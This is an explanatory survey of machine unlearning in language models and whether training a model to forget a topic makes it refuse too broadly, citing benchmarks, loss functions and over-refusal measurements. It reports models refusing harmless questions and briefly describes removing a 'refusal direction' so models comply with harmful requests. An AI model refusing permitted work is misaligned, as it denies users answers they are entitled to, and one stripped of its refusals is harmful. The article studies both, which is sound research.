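# Why models trained to forget a topic may learn to refuse too broadly

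## What it means to make a model forget a topic

A large language model learns facts, styles and skills from its training text, and its developers sometimes later want to remove some of what it learned. A private person may invoke a legal right to erasure, a publisher may object that the model can recite its books, or the developers may decide that the model should not help anyone with a biological weapon. Training a new model without the unwanted text costs too much to do on request, so researchers have turned to *machine unlearning*, which is further training that removes or suppresses chosen knowledge in an existing model.

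*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses the novelist Stephen King as its running example. After unlearning, the model should no longer be able to name the writer of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. One would also expect it to discuss horror fiction and other novelists of King's generation as well as it did before. Training could instead produce a model that answers "I don't know" to anything that touches on horror novels or their film versions. Such a model would leak nothing about King, and its score on a general exam would hardly drop. The evidence is divided on whether training tends to produce this outcome.

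The *forget set* contains the examples or questions whose answers the model should no longer give. Researchers use the *retain set* to preserve the model's other abilities during training or to check them during testing. *Neighbour questions*, such as the Jack Torrance question, are close to the forgotten topic in wording or subject, but the model should still answer them. A *utility benchmark* is a test of general ability, used to check whether unlearning did wider damage. Researchers usually use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

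Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that the retain set in some benchmarks consists of neighbours of the target topic. Other retain sets consist of general encyclopaedia text, which gives the model little practice at the questions nearest to the target.

### Four benchmarks

Most experiments on unlearning use one of four public test suites, and they differ in what the model should lose.

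In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They trained models on this data so that they knew exactly where the models' knowledge of these authors came from. A model must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors while keeping what it knows about the rest, about real authors and about the world. One score compares the resulting model with one that never saw the forgotten authors, and another combines nine measurements on the material the model should keep.

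RWKU, a benchmark by Jin and colleagues, tests unlearning on 200 very famous people whom ordinary models can already answer questions about. An unlearning method is given only the target's name and has to generate its own training text. About 13,000 questions then test for forgetting, more than half of them adversarial (for example, using role play or a switch of language). About 11,000 others test neighbouring knowledge. Answers are scored with ROUGE, which measures word overlap between the reply and the correct answer. The score should fall for the target and stay steady for neighbouring knowledge. The benchmark also includes MMLU and other general tests.

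*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests forgetting on either a collection of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. A model that forgets the news articles should retain other BBC articles, and one that forgets the books should retain the contents of a Harry Potter fan wiki. *MUSE* uses six criteria: whether the model still reproduces the text, whether it still answers questions about it, whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data, how well the model does on the retained material, how well the method handles larger requests, and how well it handles repeated ones.

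Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. After unlearning, a model's accuracy on these questions should drop, ideally to the 25% expected from random guessing, while its scores on MMLU and a test of conversation stay the same. The model should also keep its knowledge of general biology and of defensive measures such as biosafety protocols. Li and colleagues had collected retain sets specific to each subject, but they used general Wikipedia text instead because their method worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still pairs WMDP with the same kind of retain text and uses MMLU to measure utility.

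### The retraining standard

The original gold standard for making a model forget is to retrain it from scratch without the deleted data, which is stricter than requiring a low score on a list of questions. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) trace this standard to work on smaller models, mostly classifiers.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state it formally. Write D for the training data, F for the forget set, and R for what remains of D without F. Exact unlearning requires that the updated model follow the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch on R. (It is a distribution because training involves chance, so that two runs on the same data give different models.) A common relaxed version, which borrows from the theory of differential privacy, requires that for every set S of possible outcomes

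Pr[updated model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are close to zero, no test can tell the two models apart much better than by guessing.

TOFU comes closest to testing whether a model that has unlearned something matches one that never learned it. Its questions are about fictitious authors, whom the model learns about in a short final stage of training, so repeating that stage without some of them takes little compute. Maini and colleagues then ask both the unlearned and the retrained model the questions about the omitted authors, called the forget set. For each question, they compute how probable a few wrong answers are relative to a paraphrase of the right one. They count the forgetting as good if a statistical test cannot distinguish the two models' ratios.

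The standard is much harder to apply to knowledge that a model acquired in its main training, both because of the cost and because nobody can find all the relevant text. A well-known fact may have come from thousands of documents. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a request to forget a fact or a capability need not correspond to any identifiable part of the training data.

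The retrained model can also behave in ways that the person who wanted the deletion would dislike. Yuan and colleagues tested TOFU's reference model on questions about authors absent from its training data. One author's parents were a civil engineer and an unemployed woman, but the model said they were a renowned makeup artist and a research scientist. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed the replies to 74% of the forget-set questions as hallucinations. A retrained model will also keep stating a deleted fact correctly if that fact appears elsewhere in the remaining data.

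Most work on language models tests behaviour by asking a question and checking whether the model still gives the old answer. A model that matches the retraining standard would often guess, and some guesses would overlap with the truth. Yuan and colleagues measured an average ROUGE of 0.41 between the reference model's replies and the right answers. A model that refuses every question can push that figure towards zero, which counts as better forgetting on a behavioural test but as a departure from the reference model under the retraining standard. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about privacy, since a model that assigns abnormally low probability to the deleted text reveals that the text was once in its training data.

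### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues would use the term "machine unlearning" only for deleting a precisely specified set of training data, with the result judged against a retrained model or the best available substitute. By that standard, RWKU measures suppression of knowledge, and WMDP measures suppression of a capability. MUSE meets the standard in part, because its privacy score uses a retrained model but its memorisation scores do not. TOFU meets it as designed, but Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers dropped its reference model and only checked whether the old answers had disappeared.

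Their best argument concerns what they call derived capabilities. Suppose a company trains a model on worked mathematical solutions from a rival's system without permission, and must later make the model unlearn them. The model could refuse every problem in that collection and still keep the general mathematical skill it gained from the solutions. Testing it only on questions from the forget set would suggest that the unlearning had worked. A model that had never seen the solutions would lack whatever part of that skill came from them, and only a comparison with such a model would expose the difference.

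There are practical reasons to use "unlearning" in the wider sense. Liu and colleagues define it to include removing capabilities as well as the influence of data, and they consider removing capabilities more useful for safety. A developer worried about pathogens cares little about which papers the model learned virology from. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK* that what is enough depends on the purpose. They say data-protection law may require removing the knowledge itself, whereas controlling the output may be enough for harmful material. Yoon and colleagues agree that such goals are worth pursuing and that retraining a frontier model is often infeasible. They could also accept qualified terms such as "behavior unlearning", provided that authors who claim deletion test for it.

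They seem right that a refusal does not show that the knowledge is gone, and Xu and colleagues warn against the same inference. But the wider usage is entrenched, and only it fits a developer who wants a model to stop revealing a topic. More importantly, under the retraining standard the model should still know whatever it would learn from the remaining data, but when the goal is to forget a topic, somebody has to decide where the topic ends and express that decision through a forget set and a retain set. Forgetting King, whom Yoon and colleagues also use as their example, might mean losing his biography, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the adaptations.

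### What comes back in place of the answer

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) prints several models' replies to one question about the events before Britney Spears's 13-year conservatorship, a court-ordered guardianship. An unmodified Llama model answers correctly. After unlearning with either of two methods, it invents scandals. After a third, it lists celebrity names and then repeats "2007", and after a fourth, it replies politely that it cannot verify the information. Another model begins with its trained refusal, "No idea", and then produces text about a rock band.

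These replies cover most of the possibilities: a correct answer, an invented one, gibberish, and a *refusal*, which declines to answer or says that the model does not know. The remaining one is *topic avoidance*, where the reply steers away from what the user asked without openly refusing. Avoidance is harder to recognise. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model asked for the full name of an author in the TOFU dataset replies that the name "is not mentioned" and adds a stray word. A scorer could classify that as avoidance, a refusal or mild gibberish.

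Which of these appears depends a good deal on the type of training. In *refusal-based unlearning*, the developer specifies the reply. Maini and colleagues paired forget-set questions with 100 variants of "I do not know the answer" and trained the model on the pairs. *Suppression-based unlearning* lowers the probability of the old answer without specifying a replacement. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, runs the usual training step in reverse. Yuan and colleagues make the same distinction but call the two types "targeted" and "untargeted". Ren and colleagues use "suppression" differently because they classify methods by intention. They count training on refusals as suppression, since the knowledge may remain in the model, and gradient ascent as attempted removal.

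Jin and colleagues found, roughly as expected, that training a model on refusals, or simply instructing it to behave as if it had forgotten, usually led to refusals, while gradient ascent and a gentler related method tended to produce wrong answers. The explanation for a model that refuses too much therefore depends on how it was trained. If its developer trained it on refusals, the model is giving the reply it was taught, but to more questions than intended. If the developer only penalised the old answers, the model learned to refuse without being shown refusals, which would be more surprising.

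### Two claims about refusing too much

Some refusals that look too broad are what the deployer wanted. TOFU and RWKU both concern what Maini and colleagues call entity-level forgetting, where the model should lose everything about a person. Under that goal, a model that declines every question about Stephen King is behaving as intended. The same behaviour is a failure when the target is only one part of a person's life. Peleg and colleagues built forget sets on Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship, and a model that will no longer discuss Jobs at all refuses too much. Similarly, in MUSE, a model that refuses all talk of Harry Potter forgets the books but also fails on the fan wiki, which it should still know.

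*Over-refusal* therefore means refusing a question that the model should answer, given where the developer drew the boundary. We can call it a *broad refusal shortcut* when a model meets its forgetting goal by refusing or avoiding a whole area of questions, including ones it should answer. Peleg and colleagues test for this kind of damage, including refusals, with questions at graded distances from the topic to be forgotten. For a model that should forget the Challenger disaster, these include questions about the year of the shuttle's first flight and the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the seabed.

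The weaker of two claims about the shortcut is that the objective permits it. One model might lose only its knowledge of King, while another also refuses questions about film adaptations and every other horror novelist. If the forget set contains only questions about King, the retain set is general text and the utility benchmark is MMLU, the two models may score almost the same, and nothing in the objective favours the selective one. An argument and an example are enough to establish this claim, but it weakens as developers add more related topics to the retain set.

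The strong claim is that optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training, tend to end at the shortcut of broad refusal. This does not follow from the weak claim, because an objective that allows broad refusal may equally allow selective forgetting, invented answers or gibberish. Where a run ends will depend on the starting model, the training examples and the method. Only experiments can show how often runs end in broad refusal, and they have to include the runs that ended elsewhere. Jin and colleagues got wrong answers from gradient ascent, and most of the replies were not refusals, which is already a reason to doubt the strong claim.

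## Why the training objective can favour refusing too much

Most unlearning methods train a model on the sum of two terms, one for what it should lose and one for what it should keep. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, write the sum in roughly this form:

minimise over θ: E_F[ℓ_f(y | x; θ)] + λ · E_R[ℓ_r(y | x; θ)]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a question and y is its answer in the data. F is the forget set, and R is the set of retain examples used in training, usually a small sample of what the model should keep. E_F and E_R are averages over those sets. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model stops giving the old answers, and the retain loss ℓ_r falls as it gets better at giving the answers it should keep. The positive number λ sets how much the retain term counts.

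The usual retain loss is the ordinary training loss, −log p_θ(y | x), where p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to answer y after question x. A common alternative penalises any departure from the original model's probabilities on the retain questions. Raising λ can improve forgetting as well as utility, even though it gives the retain loss more weight. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that both improved on TOFU as λ rose from 0 to 2, and that forgetting got worse only above 2. They suspect that the retain term preserves the form of a normal answer while the forget term removes the facts.

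Both averages cover only the listed examples, so a question in neither set adds nothing to the loss, whatever the model replies. How the model answers such a question depends on how training on the listed questions generalises. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, call the objective underspecified because a low score on the forget set can come from real forgetting, indiscriminate refusal, random guessing or a model that no longer works. The utility benchmark may also be independent of R, as it is in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025).

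### Four forget losses

Gradient ascent has the simplest forget loss:

L_GA = E_F[log p_θ(y | x)]

Minimising this loss lowers the probability of the old answers. Because a logarithm has no lower limit, the loss can always fall further. Zhang, Lin and colleagues show in a simple classifier that the updates do not shrink once an answer is gone. In their TOFU runs, the model's utility soon dropped to zero and its replies turned into gibberish. The loss does not specify when to stop or what should replace the old answer.

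Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which the same paper introduced, deals with the stopping problem:

L_NPO = (2/β) · E_F[log(1 + (p_θ(y | x) / p_ref(y | x))^β)]

Here p_ref is the original model's probability and β is a positive constant. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2p_θ^β / (p_θ^β + p_ref^β). This weight equals 1 at the start and approaches 0 as the old answer becomes improbable, so each example stops changing the model once the model has forgotten it. As β goes to zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. NPO still does not specify what the model should say instead of the old answer. A refusal, a wrong name and a string of nonsense lower the loss equally if they make the old answer equally unlikely.

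Fine-tuning on "I don't know" specifies the replacement:

L_IDK = −E[log p_θ(r | x)], with x from the forget set and r from a list of refusals

This is the loss that Maini and colleagues add to a plain retain loss with λ = 1. They list it under "preference optimization", having found true preference optimisation unstable. The loss has no term for the old answer y. Yuan and colleagues observed that such training hardly changed the probability of the original answers, even as the model's replies turned into refusals. The loss also doesn't specify which feature of a question should trigger the refusal. A model could learn to refuse when it sees King's name, the subject of novelists, questions of the form "Who wrote ...?", or any question at all.

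Direct preference optimisation (DPO) was designed for training on human comparisons between two replies. For unlearning, the refusal r becomes the preferred reply and the old answer y the rejected one:

L_DPO = −(1/β) · E[log σ(β log(p_θ(r | x) / p_ref(r | x)) − β log(p_θ(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)))]

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Deleting the refusal term from this formula gives NPO, up to a constant factor. Only the difference between the two logarithms matters, so the loss can fall even while the refusal becomes less likely, as long as the old answer becomes less likely faster. DPO therefore does not fully determine the replacement either, and like the "I don't know" loss it has no term for questions outside the forget set.

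For all four losses, a model that refuses everything can do as well on the forget term as one that refuses only what it should. Only the "I don't know" loss and DPO specifically train the model to refuse. In the TOFU runs of Zhang, Lin and colleagues, models trained with either of these losses tended to reply "I don't know" to common-sense questions too, while models trained with NPO and a retain loss gave fluent wrong answers about the forgotten authors and correct answers to other questions.

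### A toy case

A small calculation, with invented numbers and meant only as an illustration, gives the conditions under which broad refusal is the better choice on paper. Suppose that a developer compares finished models by

score = ½ (1 − leakage) + ½ utility,

where leakage is the share of forget questions that the model still answers correctly, and utility is its share of correct answers on a general test. Neighbour questions make up a share w of that test.

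One candidate is a broad refuser. It leaks nothing, fails every neighbour question and answers everything else correctly, so it scores 1 − w/2. The other candidate is selective but imperfect. It leaks on a fraction e of the forget questions and wrongly refuses a fraction d of the neighbour questions, which gives 1 − e/2 − wd/2. The broad refuser wins when

w(1 − d) < e.

The left side is the extra utility the broad refuser loses, and the right side is the leakage it avoids. Suppose the selective model leaks on 5% of forget questions and wrongly refuses 10% of neighbour questions. If neighbour questions make up 2% of the utility test (w = 0.02), the broad refuser scores 0.990 and the selective model 0.974. If they make up 20%, the scores are 0.900 and 0.965. The ranking flips at about 5.6%. With Stephen King as the target and MMLU as the test, w is probably close to zero, so almost any leakage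 would give the selective model the lower score.

This case assumes that the broad refuser does no damage outside the neighbourhood, that the scorer counts a refusal as perfect forgetting, and that the selective model cannot forget perfectly. The last assumption matters most, because with e = 0 the broad refuser never wins as long as the test has any neighbour questions that the selective model answers. The case also gives forgetting and utility equal weight. If forgetting instead has weight a and utility 1 − a, the broad refuser wins when (1 − a)w(1 − d) < ae, so a developer who cares more about leaks needs more neighbour questions in the test to keep the selective model ahead.

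Finally, the score is an average, so good results on many questions can hide very bad results on a few. Maini and colleagues designed TOFU's utility score to prevent this by taking the harmonic mean of its nine measurements, which is low if any one of them is near zero. With eight measurements at 1 and the ninth at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.89 and the harmonic mean is 0.08. This protects neighbour questions only if they are measured separately, as questions about TOFU's remaining invented authors are. If the neighbours are a few questions in a large exam, failing them barely lowers the exam's accuracy, so it barely lowers the harmonic mean either.

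A developer uses the toy score to choose between models, while training minimises a separate loss. The choice still matters because unlearning results depend heavily on settings. Peleg and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for each method and found that higher rates improved forgetting but damaged retained knowledge. A developer who picks from such a range using a test with few neighbour questions will tend to choose a more aggressive setting than one who tests the neighbours properly.

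### Why training might end in broad refusal

None of this explains why training would produce a model that refuses too broadly when many other models would have an equally low loss. A few explanations are possible, and the amount of evidence for each varies greatly.

The simplest explanation is that one short reply fits every forget question. A model that refuses only questions about King has to distinguish them from questions about other novelists, which it doesn't have to do if it opens every reply with "I don't know". One might expect training to find this simpler rule early, but that is a conjecture. A proper test would keep the forget set fixed, vary only the number and length of the refusals, and count how often the model refuses neighbour questions. The indirect evidence is mixed. Yuan and colleagues drew their refusals from 100 templates and still saw them spread to most of the retain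 questions, so refusals can spread without identical wording. Identical wording doesn't always make them spread, either. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), every forget question had the same two-word target, "No idea", but that exact phrase never appeared in 4,000 replies to neighbour questions, which were in the retain set. The explanation also doesn't apply to gradient ascent or NPO, which don't show the model any refusals.

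A better-supported explanation is that the model represents forget questions and their neighbours in similar ways, so an update that makes it more likely to refuse one also makes it more likely to refuse the other. Yuan and colleagues argue that if the forget and retain sets have nearly the same distribution of questions, raising the probability of "I don't know" on the forget set will easily raise it on the retain set.

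The most detailed evidence comes from a related kind of training, which teaches models to admit ignorance. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe the standard method, in which the developer asks the model a large set of questions, keeps its correct answers, replaces the wrong ones with "I don't know", and trains on the result. The model then refuses many questions it could have answered. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 45.05% to 28.57%. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues used the model's internal representations to match each question labelled "I don't know" with the most similar question that had kept its answer. A substantial share of the questions labelled "I don't know" had a very close match. When they chose the training questions by the model's certainty as well as its correctness, there were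 fewer such pairs, and their full method reduced over-refusal.

This is a partial test because the full method also corrects a different problem. Models improve during training, so they learn to refuse questions they have just become able to answer. In one check, scores improved after a round of fine-tuning on 69% of the questions that had initially scored below 0.5. The repair therefore cannot show how much of the over-refusal came from similarity alone.

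Research on unlearning gives similar evidence, although much of it measures lost knowledge in general without separating out refusals. When Maini and colleagues applied gradient ascent with a retain loss to TOFU, performance fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts. Similarity of form can matter as much as similarity of subject. According to *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025), earlier work found that questions with the same sentence structure suffered most, so forgetting when the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi was born may damage the answer to when Donald Trump was born. Peleg and colleagues found that a single shared word can be enough to cause damage. After unlearning the Challenger disaster, most of their models failed when asked which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to repeat. One method was triggered by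 every capitalised "Challenger" but not by the lowercase word.

In two studies, refusals spread to similar inputs. Zhang, Jin and colleagues first fine-tuned a model to refuse questions from the forget set, with no retain examples, and report that it often refused similar questions that it should have answered. *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (2026) describes the same problem in models that take images as well as text, where a refusal component trained only on things to forget responded too strongly to inputs that partly resembled them. In both cases the training data contained no examples of when not to refuse, so the results show the effect of shared features when no training examples counteract it.

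### The refusal that is already there

Developers usually apply unlearning to chat models that have already learned to refuse harmful requests. Training them to answer "I don't know" might therefore strengthen a general tendency to refuse, which would be a smaller change than learning a new rule about King.

Much of the idea's appeal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which we can treat as points in a space with many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions, averaged those for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. They did this at different layers and positions to get candidate directions, then selected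 the most effective one for each model. Removing that direction from the activations made the models carry out harmful requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

If a single direction controls refusal, a small change to the weights could in principle trigger refusal on many questions. Later work complicates this account. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, each of which can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

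Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions differ. Yet pushing the model along any of them had almost the same effect on how often it refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. For unlearning, this suggests that a crude push towards any kind of refusal also causes over-refusal.

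Unlearning mostly teaches models to say "I don't know", which is about knowledge rather than harm. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of refusal in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: one that the model should refuse because nobody could know the answer, one that it should refuse on safety grounds, and an answerable version of each. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected "don't know" refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on "don't know" refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above chance.

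Son and colleagues also trained models to give safety refusals and "I don't know" answers, one after the other. General ability and factual accuracy fell substantially when safety came first, which is the order a developer follows when unlearning on a safety-trained model. The reverse order preserved both. This fits the idea that new refusals build on old ones, but the models in both orders began as chat models with safety training, so the existing refusal behaviour cannot by itself explain the difference.

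*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) comes closest to testing this directly. It used a form of unlearning that shifts the model's internal representations along a chosen vector. With a refusal vector, the model's refusal score on harmless instructions was 37.5, compared with 9.6 with a random vector and 8.6 before unlearning. Unlearning can therefore cause broad refusal when it uses a refusal vector. But ordinary training doesn't normally aim unlearning at the refusal direction, so the random vector is the more realistic comparison, and it barely raised the refusal score.

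Some evidence also counts against the idea. Zhang, Jin and colleagues say that models rarely refuse ordinary questions without being trained to, and they had to teach their models to refuse forget questions before reinforcement learning could reward it. Peleg and colleagues deliberately used an existing refusal, taking their method's target from the model's own replies to questions about nonexistent facts, and that model stayed fairly selective, as the results below show. Researchers can use the refusal directions to induce broad refusal, but it is still a conjecture that ordinary unlearning induces it in the same way. A good test would be to run the same "I don't know" training on a chat model and on the version of it without safety training.

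### What neighbour questions in the retain set change

The objective already includes a term meant to prevent broad refusal, the retain loss. If R contains a neighbour question and the model refuses it with probability 0.99, the correct answer has a probability of at most 0.01, so the loss on that question is at least −log(0.01), or about 4.6. A model that answers the same question confidently and correctly has a loss close to zero. The weak claim, that the objective permits broad refusal, therefore fails for every kind of question that R covers well. It can still hold for questions that R covers poorly, or when the retain loss does not work as intended, which sometimes happens when the forget loss trains on refusals.

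Peleg and colleagues tested coverage by training six methods on two versions of the data for the Challenger disaster. In the coarse version, the forget set had direct questions about the disaster and the retain set had questions on related topics. The fine version added reversed questions to the forget set. Its retain set also included general knowledge questions, questions about the shuttle's other missions, questions that shared wording with the forget questions, and questions that used "Challenger" in another sense. In the table, "facts revealed" is the percentage of facts to be forgotten that the model revealed in response to at least one test question, and "retain accuracy" is the average accuracy on all the questions the model should still answer. The original model scored 100 on facts revealed and 51.1 on retain accuracy.

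| Method | Facts revealed, coarse data | Facts revealed, fine data | Retain accuracy, coarse data | Retain accuracy, fine data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU (forgetting as constrained optimisation) | 92 | 36 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU (redirects internal activations) | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn (trained on "No idea") | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
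| JensUn++ (trained on a natural refusal) | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

Retain accuracy almost doubled for gradient ascent and rose for every other method except NPO, which lost a point but forgot far more. The fine version also changed the forget set, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra retain questions. Low accuracy can also mean wrong answers or gibberish, not just refusals.

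The results for JensUn++ on the coarse data look much like the toy case. Its average retain accuracy fell by only four points, and its general knowledge score was 87%, compared with 86% before. But the coarse retain set did not cover questions about the shuttle Challenger that were unrelated to the disaster, and accuracy on those fell from 44% to zero. A developer who checked only the average or general knowledge would have missed this drop.

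With the fine data, the same method did much better on the nearest questions. Peleg and colleagues had a Llama model forget four topics in a row. The share of facts it revealed dropped from 95% to 3%, while overall retain accuracy fell only from 53.2% to 51.6%. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 38.7% on the nearest questions, and from 57.2% to 54.6% on distant topics absent from the retain set. A second model, from the Ministral family, lost more on the nearest questions, falling from 38.7% to 29.3%. Training on neighbour questions evidently protects accuracy on other questions too, though the protection is weakest for those closest to the forgotten topic.

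*Unlearning That Lasts* counted refusals after applying the earlier JensUn method with neighbour questions in the retain set. It collected 4,000 replies by asking 400 of these questions in ten wordings each. Refusals made up 3.4% of the replies, and another 0.8% repeated fragments of a refusal. The refusal rate varied by topic, from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. Because these questions came from the training data, the low rates show that the retain loss worked on the questions it covered, but they are weaker evidence about neighbour questions left out of the retain set.

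These results seem to conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues, who blamed over-refusal on giving similar questions opposite labels. Adding close neighbours to the retain set creates such pairs, yet it helped. This is probably because the labels in the two cases follow different rules. Zhu and colleagues labelled questions by whether the model had answered them correctly. They argue that this is only weakly related to how the model represents a question, so similar questions often get opposite labels for no reason the model can detect. In unlearning, the label depends on the topic, which is usually visible in the question itself. Zhang, Jin and colleagues use this by taking a forget question and replacing "Stephen King" with "J.K. Rowling". The two questions are almost identical, but the model can tell from the name which one to refuse. Such swaps are easy when the target is a person, but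 harder when the developer wants to remove part of a subject, such as the dangerous part of virology, because no single word separates what the model should refuse from what it should answer.

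## How over-refusal is measured, and what utility benchmarks miss

A developer has to ask a model about other horror novelists to find out that it has stopped discussing them. The established tests for this failure come from safety training, where a model that learns to refuse harmful requests often starts to refuse harmless ones that resemble them.

### Harmless questions that look harmful

In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with a second, harmful meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, or a grim historical event. The researchers also made small edits to the safe questions to create 200 unsafe ones, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person", so that a model couldn't get a perfect score by answering everything.

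Three of the researchers labelled every reply as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, where the model refuses and answers in the same reply. Llama 2, run with Meta's system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. A small Mistral model refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also complied with most of the unsafe ones. GPT-4 performed best, fully refusing 6.4% of the safe questions and 97.5% of the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues think the models reacted to words such as "killing" and ignored the rest of the sentence. The word "Challenger" had a similar effect on one of Peleg and colleagues' unlearned models.

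Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench* by automatically generating prompts that sound risky but are harmless. They had an open model write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrite each one into five such prompts. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. The benchmark also includes 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

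Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard safe ones, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). A correlation across different developers' models cannot establish that safety causes over-refusal, but Cui and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives stronger evidence. When they told four models to be helpful and safe, all four refused more of both kinds of prompt. The amount of over-refusal that came with the added safety varied a good deal between models. GPT-3.5 refused around 35% more toxic prompts and around 55% more harmless ones, while a large Mistral model refused around 20% more toxic prompts and around 10% more harmless ones.

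### Where current models stand

XSTest is now too easy to distinguish between the leading models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models in August 2026 on the prompts from ten public suites. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models both labelled it as one. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused on XSTest, OR-Bench's hard set and FalseReject, a suite from 2025.

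| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard set | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

The newer suites deliberately collect prompts that provoke refusals, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. The rates also exclude prompts that were blocked before reaching the model. Anthropic runs a separate classifier in front of Opus 5, and it blocked another 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Including those raises Opus 5's rate from 6.2%, the lowest of the six models, to 23.6%, the third highest.

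The developers report similar results. Anthropic places Opus 5's over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model, which agrees with Jordan's figures for the refusals the model itself wrote. In the September 2026 system card for its newer Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that over-refusal is rare but that its classifiers will continue to block some benign uses. OpenAI reported the same month that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at handling unsafe requests safely and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. On coding requests related to computer security, however, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more often.

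### Refusing because of harm and claiming not to know

All of these suites test for refusals on grounds of harm. A model that has unlearned Stephen King could pass every one of them and still answer "I don't know" to any question about horror novels, because the suites contain almost no questions about novels. XSTest includes some plain factual questions, such as one about Queen Elizabeth II's date of birth, but these would reveal over-refusal only if the developer had removed a closely related topic.

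The scoring rules also fit unlearning badly. Röttger and colleagues define a full refusal as a statement that the model *will not* answer, and they count any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, even an inaccurate one. This makes sense for measuring excessive caution, but after unlearning it would give full marks to a model that had forgotten every neighbouring novelist and made up its answers.

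No published study appears to have run XSTest or OR-Bench on a model trained to forget a topic. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used XSTest in the reverse situation, on models trained to unlearn their refusals. *Beyond Forgetting* came closest by measuring refusals of harmless instructions after unlearning.

Running XSTest before and after ordinary "I don't know" training would take little effort, and it would test whether the training strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse. If it does, the model should refuse more XSTest questions after forgetting King, even though they have nothing to do with him. If the refusal rate stayed the same, the model might still refuse questions about other novelists, so the developer would need to test those too.

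### What forget scores and general exams miss

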